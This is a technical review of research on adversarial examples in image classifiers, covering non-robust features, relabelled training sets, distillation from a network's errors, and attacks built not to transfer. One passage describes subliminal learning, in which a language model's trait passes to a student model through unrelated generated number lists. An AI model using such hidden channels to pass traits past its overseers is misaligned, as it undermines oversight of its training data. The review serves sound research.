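In the random-label set, the object doesn't help predict the label, because a cat is as likely to be labelled "cat" as "deer". A network that learned only from the visible objects would be right about 10 per cent of the time. In the shifted-label set, the object predicts the label perfectly. A network could fit all the training images by learning to recognise cats and call them deer, but it would get every ordinary test image wrong. To do better than chance on those test images, the new network has to rely on the perturbations, even though recognising the objects is an easy alternative during training.

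For example, in the earlier classifier with a robust measurement x1 and a non-robust measurement x2, an attack of length 0.2 on a typical positive example lowers x2 from 0.1 to −0.1 and hardly changes x1. Shifting the labels makes the attacked example negative, so in the new training set x2 still has the same sign as the label, while x1 has the opposite sign.

The best linear classifier for this set has weights of about (−4, 250), compared with (4, 250) for the original data, so its weight on x1 has the wrong sign. It still gives an ordinary positive example a positive score, −4 + 25 = 21, and misclassifies only about five ordinary examples in 100,000. A classifier that used x1 alone, with the wrong sign, would misclassify about 98 per cent of them.

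In the random-label set, robust features can still weakly predict the assigned label, a problem the shifted-label set avoids. An attack cannot reverse a robust feature within the size limit, but it can move it slightly towards the target class. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and that an attack can change by 0.1. With random labels, a cat labelled "cat" ends up at 1.1 and a cat labelled "dog" at 0.9, while a dog labelled "cat" ends up at −0.9 and a dog labelled "dog" at −1.1. Multiplying each value by 1 if the label is "cat" and by −1 if it is "dog" gives 1.1, −0.9, −0.9 and 1.1. These average 0.1, so the feature is slightly correlated with the assigned label.

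Even with a correlation this weak, a new classifier that has only this feature will give it a small positive weight, and any positive weight is enough to classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly. This effect is called robust feature leakage. With shifted labels, all four values are −0.9, so a new classifier that uses only this feature misclassifies every ordinary image.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

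Networks trained on the original images reached 95.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 96.6 per cent on Restricted ImageNet. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues also made both CIFAR-10 sets with an adversarially trained network instead of the standard ResNet-50. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images.

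| Experiment | Network that made the images | Random-label set | Shifted-label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 62.0% | 33.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10 per cent, so the new network learned a good deal about ordinary images from both sets made with a standard network. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy was 55 per cent after training on the random-label set and 44 per cent after training on the shifted-label set. Both figures are higher than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets predicts, so tuning to the test images is unlikely to have produced the result.

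The Restricted ImageNet figures look better than they are because dogs account for 118 of the collection's 203 ImageNet classes. A classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent if every ImageNet class supplied the same number of test images. The new networks could not have learned to do this from label frequencies, because random labels are all equally common and the most common shifted label belongs to the class after dogs, which is small. But much of the score still depends on a single class, so the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

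Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the new networks had learned to recognise the object and name the next class. They gave every ordinary test image its shifted label, so that cats counted as deer, and measured accuracy again. The network trained on images from the standard ResNet-50 matched the true label 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 per cent of the time, so it had learned some of this rule but relied more on the perturbations. The network trained on images from the adversarially trained model matched the true label 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned the rule.

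The control shows that running a targeted attack and relabelling the images is not enough to teach a new network the true classes. However, the control's adversarially trained network uses fewer non-robust features and is also harder to fool. At a perturbation size of 0.5, the adversarially trained model of Ilyas and colleagues still classified 70.9 per cent of test images correctly, so many of the attacks in the control presumably failed to produce the target class. Either difference could explain the new network's low accuracy, although under the shared-feature explanation the adversarially trained network is harder to fool because it uses fewer non-robust features.

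The 25.2 per cent for random labels is well above chance, even though the adversarially trained network that made the images relies mainly on robust features. Robust feature leakage would explain this. The figure could also have been higher, because Ilyas and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, and test accuracy fell during training on these images.

Crawford and colleagues came within two points of the original result for random labels, but their result for shifted labels, 33.4 per cent, was ten points lower, though still more than three times chance. Data augmentation may be part of the reason. Their usual training procedure for CIFAR-10 includes random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ilyas and colleagues used augmentation for the random-label set but not for the shifted-label set. Random changes to an image could plausibly disturb a small perturbation more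 than they disturb the object, which would push the network towards the backwards rule. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the two studies may differ in other ways.

Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had already reproduced the result independently in 2019, using code they wrote themselves. The online journal Distill had invited other researchers to examine the work, and Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) describe the checks in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Goh reproduced both sets under an L2 limit, and Nakkiran reproduced the shifted-label set under both L2 and L-infinity limits. Both had been sceptical at first, but Nakkiran found that the effect was easy to produce and persisted when he varied the settings.

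### Measuring the leakage

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, also tried to measure how much of the random-label result could come from leakage. His features were the ten class scores of a linear classifier that had been made robust on CIFAR-10. Because these features are linear, he could calculate exactly how much a perturbation of a given length can change them. He then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these features, and tested it on ordinary images.

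With random labels, this classifier reached 23.5 per cent. Because it could use only robust features, Goh concluded that these features explain at least 23.5 points of the new network's accuracy, which he gave as 88 per cent. He called this a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might account for more.

Goh's total of 88 per cent for the random-label set does not match the 63.3 per cent in the original experiment, and he does not explain where it comes from. His total for the shifted-label set, 44 per cent, does match the original 43.7. The 88 may come from the Restricted ImageNet result of 87.9 per cent, which would be the wrong comparison for features built from CIFAR-10. It may also come from a different CIFAR-10 experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues changed unrelated images until the last hidden layer of a standard network responded to them as it did to the originals.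 A network trained on those images reached 87.7 per cent. Or Goh's own version of the random-label set may have given a higher score.

How large the leakage looks depends on the total used. Goh's 23.5 points are 27 per cent of 88 but 37 per cent of 63.3. Guessing alone would give ten points of each score, and without those points the shares are 17 and 25 per cent. On any of these measures, robust features could account for a substantial minority of the accuracy. However, a linear classifier's score shows only what the features make possible, and the new network may not use them in the same way.

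The features may also be less robust than the argument needs. Goh certified them against perturbations of length 0.25, but Ilyas and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 0.5. A feature that keeps its sign at 0.25 may change sign at 0.5, so some of the 23.5 per cent could come from features that Ilyas and colleagues would call non-robust.

With shifted labels, the same ten features gave below-chance accuracy of 6.81 per cent. This is expected if the robust features still pointed to the original class. Goh found no evidence of leakage in this set and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy, as originally claimed.

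In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one of the main reasons they had built the shifted-label set. They still consider the random-label set useful because it shows that PGD changes features of the data and that a network can learn from labels that look meaningless to people. They rely on the shifted-label set for the claim that non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images.

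*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) later ran a check with nonlinear features, but on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can push many different images towards a class. It compared classifiers trained on the fixed features of different networks. Test accuracy was 36.9 per cent with features from a naturally trained network and 22.3 per cent with features from a robust one, which suggests that the perturbations contain some information that the robust features miss. A version with shifted labels also left a small signal that leakage could not explain. Universal perturbations are a special case, so these figures do not estimate leakage in the sets made with ordinary PGD.

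Leakage matters for the dispute between the two explanations because it lets a mostly geometric attack succeed on the random-label set. In the earlier linear model, the learned part has length 1, the leftover part has length 3, and every ordinary image is zero along the leftover directions. Suppose every ordinary image has a score of 1 for its own class. A perturbation of length 0.63 changes that score to −1, and nine-tenths of the change comes from the leftover directions. Along the learned direction, the image moves only from 1 to 0.8.

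If the labels are random, half of the images keep their own class and move to 1.2, while the other half end up 0.8 on the wrong side of their new label. On average, the images lie 0.2 towards their assigned label, so a new linear model trained by gradient descent from weights near zero ends up with a small positive weight on the learned direction. The leftover directions contribute nothing on ordinary images, so this weight determines the model's predictions, and it classifies every ordinary image correctly. If the labels are shifted, every image is 0.8 on the wrong side, so the weight is negative and the new model classifies every ordinary image incorrectly.

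The prediction that a new model learns nothing from geometric perturbations therefore holds only if they don't affect the predictive directions. Real perturbations probably do, so success on the random-label set is weak evidence against the geometric explanation. Success on the shifted-label set is much stronger evidence, because there the small leak would mislead the model.

The shifted-label result also counters Goh's earlier objection that the formal definition of a non-robust feature covers a mixture of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile, useless one. An attack would change only the useless part of such a mixture. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a network trained on the shifted-label set would then connect the predictive part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. The networks did not fail, so at least some of the fragile part must itself be predictive.

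### From learning to transfer

These experiments show that the perturbations contain predictive information. If this information also explains transfer, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, an architecture that learns more from a ResNet-50's adversarial images should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made to fool that ResNet-50.

Ilyas et al. trained five architectures on the shifted-label set made with the ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the shifted-label set were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's examples.

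The pattern also appeared for targeted transfer. This is useful evidence because a merely fragile architecture would make more mistakes of every kind, with no particular tendency toward the class the attacker chose.

With only five points, however, the usual 95 per cent interval for even a correlation of 0.9 would run from about 0.09 to 0.99. The points are also not fully independent, because the transfer rates and training sets all depend on the same source network. A quirk of that network would affect every point.

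A more serious problem is that similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. An architecture that resembles it may share sensitivities that don't come from features in the data, which would raise the transfer rate. It may also be better at learning the particular patterns in perturbations made with a ResNet-50, which would raise its accuracy after training on the shifted-label set. The two numbers would then rise together even though part of the transfer had nothing to do with predictive features. Architectural similarity can matter a great deal, as it did between deepfake detectors with the same backbone.

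Resemblance between the two networks cannot explain the whole pattern, because the new network must learn something that predicts the class to be accurate on ordinary images. But resemblance could explain why some architectures learn more of these predictive features than others. Engstrom and colleagues allow for this, saying they never meant to attribute adversarial examples to the dataset alone. They suggest that only certain architectures might be able to learn these features.

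Because the experiment used a single ResNet-50 as the source, its results fit both explanations. Repeating it with source networks from several families could separate them. If the same architectures learned most whatever the source, the better explanation would be their ability to learn non-robust features. If each architecture instead learned most from sources like itself, and was also easiest for them to fool, the better explanation would be its resemblance to the source.

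Engstrom and colleagues added one more point to the graph, for a training set that Nakkiran had made from adversarial examples built not to transfer. It fell on the same trend line, with little transfer and little learning. This point differs from the others in its perturbations, so similarity between architectures is a less natural explanation for it.

### How much of the agreement predictive features explain

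The objects in the shifted-label set mislead the new network, and sensitivities unrelated to the label cannot help it classify ordinary images, so its accuracy must come from predictive information in the perturbations. Results from the five architectures link this information to transfer. The best reading is therefore that some transferable perturbations carry patterns that an independently trained network can use to classify ordinary images, which is enough to reject a purely geometric explanation.

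The 43.7 per cent accuracy does not measure how much of the gradient alignment between models, or of the length of each perturbation, comes from predictive features. A new network can learn a pattern that makes up only a small part of each perturbation if the pattern recurs in enough images. The rest of the perturbation may lie in directions that ordinary images do not occupy. A common architecture could even make those directions the same in every model, and the test would not reveal it, because they add nothing to a model's score for an ordinary image.

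The score can also understate how predictive the non-robust features are. If the unoccupied directions separate the relabelled classes more easily than those features do, the new network may rely on them and learn less of what would help it on ordinary images. The network can also learn from the objects instead of the non-robust features, as the 16.2 per cent for the backwards rule shows. Crawford and colleagues add that the network is trained and tested on different distributions of images, and that the perturbations may use too few of the available features to teach the whole task.

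*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) trained a network only on unmodified images with wrong labels, and the network could still classify ordinary test images. Perturbations are therefore not the only way to pass on what a network has learned.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears on the role of architecture. For each training image, they changed an unrelated image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training image. They then trained a new network on the changed images in the standard way, giving each the label of its corresponding training image. They wanted to keep the features that the adversarially trained network uses and make all others useless for predicting the label.

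The new network classified 85.4 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 48.2 per cent under an attack of length 0.25. A network given standard training on the original images classified only 4.5 per cent correctly under the same attack. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to any claim that ResNets or the usual training procedure produce adversarial vulnerability regardless of the dataset.

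The improvement is limited to small perturbations. Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment with L-infinity attacks. At a perturbation size of 3/255, a network trained on the altered images classified 42.2 per cent of the attacked images correctly, against 3.7 per cent for one trained on the originals. At 8/255, the network trained on the altered images scored only 2.0 per cent, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6 per cent. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network harder to fool, but the experiment does not compare the directions in which two networks are vulnerable.

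## Learning from a model's mistakes without adversarial images

When an attack succeeds, the image's label in the relabelled training set matches the attacked network's answer. A new network trained on that set is therefore learning from another network's answers, which might teach it something about ordinary images even without the perturbations. Eric Wallace of UC Berkeley raised this possibility in his 2019 reply in Distill, and tested it by training networks on another network's wrong answers to unattacked images.

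### Three experiments with wrong answers

Wallace trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training images). It classified 62.5 per cent of the training images and 63.1 per cent of the test images correctly. He kept only the 18,768 of the 50,000 training images that the network had misclassified, and labelled each with the network's wrong prediction without altering the images. He then trained a second ResNet-18, with new random starting weights, on these images alone for 50 epochs. It classified 49.7 per cent of the test images correctly.

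This is about three-quarters of the first network's margin over chance (39.7 points out of 53.1). The second network cannot have achieved this by learning the most common wrong label for each kind of object, because that rule would give the wrong class every time. It must have learned from differences between images of the same class, such as those that led the first network to label one horse a frog and another a deer. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a green field "frog". A new network trained on that image would learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs.

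In another experiment, Wallace trained a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST, where it reached 99.1 per cent accuracy. He then used it to label the training images of Fashion-MNIST, which show clothing, as digits. A dress might be labelled "8", for example. A new network trained only on the clothing images and these labels classified 91.04 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the clothing images to have the same mean and variance as MNIST, accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent.

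The remaining experiment did use adversarial examples, but in two dimensions, where the decision boundary can be drawn. Wallace placed 32 points at random in a square with sides of length 1, gave each a random label from two classes, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then attacked the points with an L-infinity limit of 0.12 and trained a new network on the attacked points that the first network now misclassified, using its wrong predictions as labels. The new network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, and its boundary loosely followed that of the first. Random guessing would get 23 or more right about one time in a hundred.

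Wallace concluded that the relabelling experiments are a special case of learning from prediction errors, which does not require perturbations. He described this learning as an indirect form of distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs instead of the true labels. On this interpretation, the wrong labels contain information about the teacher, and the student uses it to recover part of the function the teacher computes.

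### Copying a function and learning its features

Engstrom and colleagues accepted the experiments but disputed the suggestion that the results compete with the shared-feature explanation. Networks with several different architectures had learned from the ResNet-50's adversarial images, so they must have copied the features it used rather than its weights, as in the shared-feature explanation.

That reply works for photographs, but a network can copy another network's function without learning predictive features. Wallace's two-dimensional points show this most clearly. Their labels were random, so no feature of a point's position could predict the label of a new point, and the first network had memorised the 32 labels. The second network still recovered many of them. Wallace tested it on the same 32 points, so its score measures how much of the first network's function it had copied. The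 CIFAR-10 test images are new and have their true labels, so copying a useless part of the first network's function would not raise the score.

Distillation therefore describes how information passes from one network to the other, and the shared-feature explanation identifies that information. The two explanations conflict only if distillation means that a student will learn the teacher's function from any inputs labelled in agreement with the teacher, whatever they contain.

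Engstrom and colleagues gave two arguments against this stronger claim. The outputs on d + 1 random points are enough to recover a linear classifier in d dimensions, but a deep network can fit arbitrary labels on more points than its training set contains. Many different functions therefore match the teacher on any set of training images, and the student could learn any of them. They cited other researchers' failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. They also cited *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which built adversarial examples that match the source network's predictions but teach new networks nothing useful.

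The linear example with leftover initial weights also contradicts the stronger claim. There, every image in the shifted-label set has the label that the source model gives it, yet the new model misclassifies every ordinary image. What a student learns depends on which patterns in its training images best explain the labels.

However, Wallace's experiments weaken the inference that a network must have learned from non-robust features if it classifies ordinary images well after training on wrong labels. A horse in a green field, labeled as a frog, could teach a network about frogs through the background, which is visible to a person and would not be removed by a small perturbation. The shifted-label set deals with this by making the visible object point consistently to the wrong class, but Wallace's CIFAR-10 set has no such control. His results are therefore compatible with the shared-feature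 explanation, but they are not evidence for it.

Distillation also doesn't explain transfer between independently trained networks. A student trained on a ResNet-50's outputs has a reason to resemble it, but Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST, and neither learned from the other's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues remark that ordinary training could also be seen as distillation, with the people who labelled the images as the teacher. Two networks trained separately on human labels would then share a teacher, but people do not use the non-robust features, so the networks would have to learn those from the images themselves.

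### When two-layer networks learn from perturbations

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) analyses theoretically when a student network will copy its teacher, using a simplified version of the relabelling experiment with two classes. Each network has one hidden layer, and only that layer's weights and offsets change during training. The teacher trains on correctly labelled inputs. An attacker then takes one step of length ε along the teacher's input gradient, towards a target class. The student, whose random starting weights are independent of the teacher's, trains either on the perturbed inputs or on the perturbations alone.

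The theoretical results hold for any data distribution, but only for very wide networks. The number of hidden neurons has to grow at least as fast as the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, that square is about 9.4 million, before any constants. In a network this wide, training barely moves each weight, so the random initialization almost entirely determines which neurons respond to which inputs. Theorists call this lazy training. The width requirement may be much stricter than necessary, since about 100 neurons were enough in the accompanying tests on artificial data with 100 dimensions.

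Under these assumptions, and for the simplest loss function, the adversarial perturbation at an input x is parallel to

(T/N) × Σₖ yₖ Φ(x, xₖ) xₖ + ξ

where T is the teacher's training time, N is the number of training inputs, and xₖ and yₖ are the k-th input and its label, +1 or −1. For the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero unless its input is positive, Φ(x, xₖ) is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron responds to both x and xₖ. The last term, ξ, is a remainder that includes the contribution of the teacher's initial weights.

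The main term is a weighted average of the training data, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. Inputs similar to x count for more. A perturbation that looks like noise can therefore contain information about the whole training set. The remainder has a roughly constant length, while the main term can grow with training time and the square root of the input dimension. In the linear example, the leftover part was three times as long as the learned part, but here longer training and larger images can make the remainder matter less. However, the main term can be small if the inputs of the two classes nearly cancel.

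In this formula, the seed affects only the remainder, so two such networks trained on the same data from independent seeds will have nearly parallel perturbations once the main term dominates. Their shared direction comes from the data. The architecture also affects it, because the type of neuron determines Φ, but only by changing how much each training input counts.

Kumano and colleagues then proved that the student gives the same answer as the teacher for any input where two weighted sums of the training data, one for each network, are both far enough from zero and have the same sign. These conditions are easier to meet with larger perturbations, longer training, more data and, above all, more input dimensions. A student trained on the perturbed inputs instead of the perturbations alone needs more data, because the inputs themselves interfere.

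More data helps because the perturbations add up faster than the images' own feature values. The earlier feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels and 10,000 images, the images' own values mostly cancel and add up to about 100 in either direction. The perturbations all push the same way and add up to 1,000, so the student learns the feature with the correct sign. With only 100 images, both sums would be about 10, and the student could easily learn the wrong sign.

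The main theorems assume random labels, so the student can learn as well from a robust feature like this one as from a non-robust one. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, explicitly does not consider whether the features in the perturbations are robust. The theory explains why a student can learn from perturbations at all, but robust feature leakage could produce the same effect.

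The theorem also guarantees only that the student agrees with the teacher, and the teacher may be wrong. It holds for any data distribution, even one with random labels, such as one of the artificial data sets that Kumano and colleagues used. With random labels, the main term is a sum of memorised examples, much like the function that Wallace's first network learned for its 32 points. The theorem therefore explains how a student copies its teacher. It supports the shared-feature explanation when the weighted average of the training data also predicts the labels of new images, as it would for the two Gaussian classes in the earlier example.

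The earlier paper reaches a similar conclusion for networks of any width, but only for training images that are nearly at right angles to one another and for perturbations that shrink as the number of images grows. It also reports experiments with ordinary convolutional networks, which the theory does not cover. The table gives students' accuracy on ordinary test images after training on images with L2 perturbations. For the last column, the perturbations were added to random noise instead of photographs, and the target labels were random.

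| Data set | Random wrong labels | Next class as label | Noise images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The noise images contain no objects, so they rule out leakage from the photographs, such as a horse in the background of a frog picture. The students still learned something from them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but did no better than chance on CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for the student to learn anything useful from it. On CIFAR-10, then, a teacher's answers were again not enough. Clothing pictures, by contrast, taught Wallace's network to recognise digits very well, perhaps because they have edges and strokes, which noise lacks.

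### When the student needs the teacher's starting weights

Some networks learn from a teacher's outputs for a reason unrelated to features of the data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on these lists, developed the same preference.

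Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether meaningful associations carry the trait from teacher to student. A model that likes cats might write more nines because of the saying that cats have nine lives, and any model that knew the saying could pick up on this. If the trait passed this way, random noise in the weights should weaken the effect by disrupting the association. They added the same noise to the teacher and the student, and the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. They concluded that the trait passes mainly through accidental connections in the weights, which the student can decode because it has the same ones. This resembles the geometric explanation, since the connections the two models share predict nothing about the world.

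The MNIST version makes the dependence on starting weights easier to see. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It never saw a digit or a digit label in training, but it classified 55.3 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly on average, with a range of 26 to 76 per cent over 100 seeds. This agrees with the original result of Cloud and colleagues, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives as over 50 per cent.

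A simplified network with one linear hidden layer shows why the shared start helps. Training changes the teacher's hidden weights from W to W + Δ. The weights C from the hidden layer to the meaningless outputs keep their initial values, because the teacher's training never uses those outputs. On a noise image x, the meaningless outputs of a student that starts from the same W and C differ from the teacher's only by CΔx. If the noise averages zero and is independent from pixel to pixel, reducing this difference moves the student's hidden weights along CᵀCΔ. The inner product of CᵀCΔ with Δ is the squared length of CΔ, which cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction. If the student starts from different weights, the mismatch comes mostly from the difference between two random networks, and correcting it has no systematic tendency to reproduce Δ.

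In the real network, Kitkana and Arora measured how closely the gradient of the student's loss on the meaningless outputs aligned with the gradient of its loss on digit classification at every step of training. The gradients were slightly aligned on 78 per cent of the steps, with a mean cosine of only 0.0075. For a network with about 270,000 weights, the cosine between two random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.002.

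To test whether this small alignment mattered, they removed from each update the component that would also have lowered the digit loss. The student's accuracy fell from 55.3 per cent to chance level, 10.1 per cent, though it matched the teacher's meaningless outputs as well as before. A milder intervention, which kept the student close to its starting outputs early in training and then gradually relaxed this constraint, only reduced accuracy to 49.0 per cent. The small alignment therefore adds up over many steps to account for almost all of the learning.

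Kitkana and Arora measure the cosine between the weight gradients of two losses within one network, so their value of 0.0075 cannot be compared with a cosine between two classifiers' input gradients. Their experiment is not evidence about adversarial transfer, and is useful here only as an example of learning that depends on what the networks had in common before training.

Later work found that subliminal learning depends less on shared starting weights than it first seemed. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026), which also used MNIST, found that the teacher and student need not start from closely matched weights, as long as their output layers are compatible. For language models not yet tuned for chat, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect does not require the same starting weights, training text, model size or architecture.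 Some cases of subliminal learning may therefore depend on something that separately trained models have in common.

In the relabelling experiments, the students did not share their teachers' initial weights. Wallace gave his second ResNet-18 new random weights, and the five architectures that learned from the ResNet-50's adversarial images included designs whose weights cannot be matched one to one with the teacher's. Whatever those students learned must have come through the images and labels. Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment is weaker evidence for this, because his teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, and sharing an architecture may have made the teacher's mistakes easier to learn from.

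## Adversarial examples built not to transfer

If transfer happens because networks use the same predictive patterns, a perturbation that fools only one network should carry none of those patterns, and a new network trained on it should learn nothing useful. In 2019, Nakkiran built such perturbations and trained a network on them. He reproduced the result that ordinary PGD finds predictive features and accepted it, but argued that networks also have many weaknesses unrelated to the data, and that an attack designed to find them will succeed.

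### Cancelling what the networks share

An attack that makes a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane follows the gradient towards "aeroplane". Photographs of aeroplanes usually have a blue background, so blueness helps to predict the class, and the gradient probably makes the picture of the dog slightly bluer. Nakkiran pictured the gradient as the sum of a feature component, which follows the ways in which real images vary, and a random component, which leads away from real images. PGD moves along both, whereas his attack tries to move only along the random component.

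He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack moves the image in the direction

−(∇L(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, x, y))

where f is the attacked network, f₁ to f₁₀ are the others, L is the loss, x is the current image, t is the target class and y is the true class. The step lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class and the other ten networks' average loss for the true class. As in PGD, the attack then brings the image back within the size limit.

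The earlier linear example, with its shared learned part of length 1 and its seed-dependent leftover part of length 3, shows why this should work. If the two gradients in the attack have equal weight, the learned part cancels, because the attacked model's gradient pushes the image against it and the other ten push the image back by the same amount. This leaves the attacked model's leftover part, plus a small contribution from the average of the other models' leftover parts. An image with a score of 1 flips the attacked model at a perturbation of length 0.35, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary attack, while a new model's score for the image does not change on average.

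The results on real networks were similar. Nakkiran ran the attack for ten steps with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 or an L2 limit of 2.5, then tested the images on a new ResNet-18 not used in the attack. An attack counted as successful if this network predicted the target class.

| Size limit | Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
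| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Avoiding transfer is almost no harder for the attacker at these perturbation sizes, so nearly every image has a non-transferring adversarial example nearby. Ten networks were enough to protect a new one, which suggests that ordinary transfer between ResNet-18s relies on sensitivities that most seeds share, rather than on chance similarities between particular pairs.

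### What a new network learns from these images

Nakkiran then used both attacks to build training sets with shifted labels, where every image carried the label of the next class, and trained a new network on each set. The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary test images, scored against the true labels and against the shifted ones.

| Size limit | Attack | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
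|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network trained on the non-transferring images mostly learned to recognise the object and predict the next class, so its accuracy on true labels was far below chance.

The PGD rows also differ from the original experiment, in which the new network matched the true labels 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted labels 16.2 per cent. Under the L-infinity limit, Nakkiran's network learned the shifted rule better than the true classes. His perturbations were larger, with an L2 limit five times the original 0.5 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.74. Larger perturbations should make the non-robust features easier to learn, so their size does not obviously explain the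 different result. He also used a smaller network and a tenth as many attack steps, and no experiment tests these changes separately.

In reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argued that if PGD added only a small trace of the target class's features, a new network would still rely mainly on the objects, whereas their own network had relied mainly on the perturbations. But in Nakkiran's L-infinity run, the new network did rely mainly on the objects. The preference for non-robust features therefore depends on the settings, although the network's 23.7 per cent accuracy on true labels must still come from the perturbations, because the shifted rule never gives the true label.

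The low accuracy of 2.5 per cent for the non-transferring images is also ambiguous, because the perturbations could carry either no features or features of the original class. The extra term in the attack lowers the other networks' loss for the true class, so it may add more cat patterns to a picture of a cat. If that picture is labelled "deer", a new network would then learn to associate cat patterns with deer.

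Random labels remove this ambiguity, because the original class no longer predicts the label. Crawford and colleagues built random-label and shifted-label sets with the same type of attack. The new network's accuracy on ordinary images was 11.3 per cent for random labels and 7.8 per cent for shifted labels, compared with 62.0 and 33.4 per cent for their ordinary PGD sets. It learned almost nothing about the target classes from the non-transferring perturbations. Robust feature leakage also seems to have nearly disappeared, as expected if the extra term cancels every movement towards the target class, whether it uses robust or non-robust features.

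### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a data set in which vulnerability arises even though the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (pixel values near +1) or all black (near −1). Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1. The label is the colour, but one label in ten is wrong.

A classifier that outputs the sign of the sum of the pixel values gets the colour of every image right, and no change of less than 0.9 per pixel can alter its answer. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

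Both kinds of noise are necessary. If there were no wrong labels, the network could fit the training data by colour alone. Without pixel noise, all white images would be identical, so no classifier could label some of them white and others black. With both, the network can tell the mislabelled white images from the rest only by their pixel noise, and Nakkiran's intuition is that it has to become very sensitive to small changes to do this.

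Fitting wrong labels can by itself force some vulnerability. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved this for data that fall into a fairly small number of clusters, each with a single correct class. With enough training images, every cluster will contain a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all the labels gives the wrong answer at that image, so every other image in the cluster is close to an error. If there are k equally large clusters and a share η of the labels is wrong, the number of training images required for this to happen with probability 1 − δ is

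(k/η) × ln(k/δ)

The squares form two clusters, so at η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 about 106 images are enough for the theorem to apply. Every image lies within 0.1 per pixel of the centre of its cluster, so any two in the same cluster are at most 0.2 apart. The theorem therefore guarantees that a classifier that fits Nakkiran's 10,000 labels is vulnerable at 0.2, but his network was vulnerable at 0.01, a change twenty times smaller.

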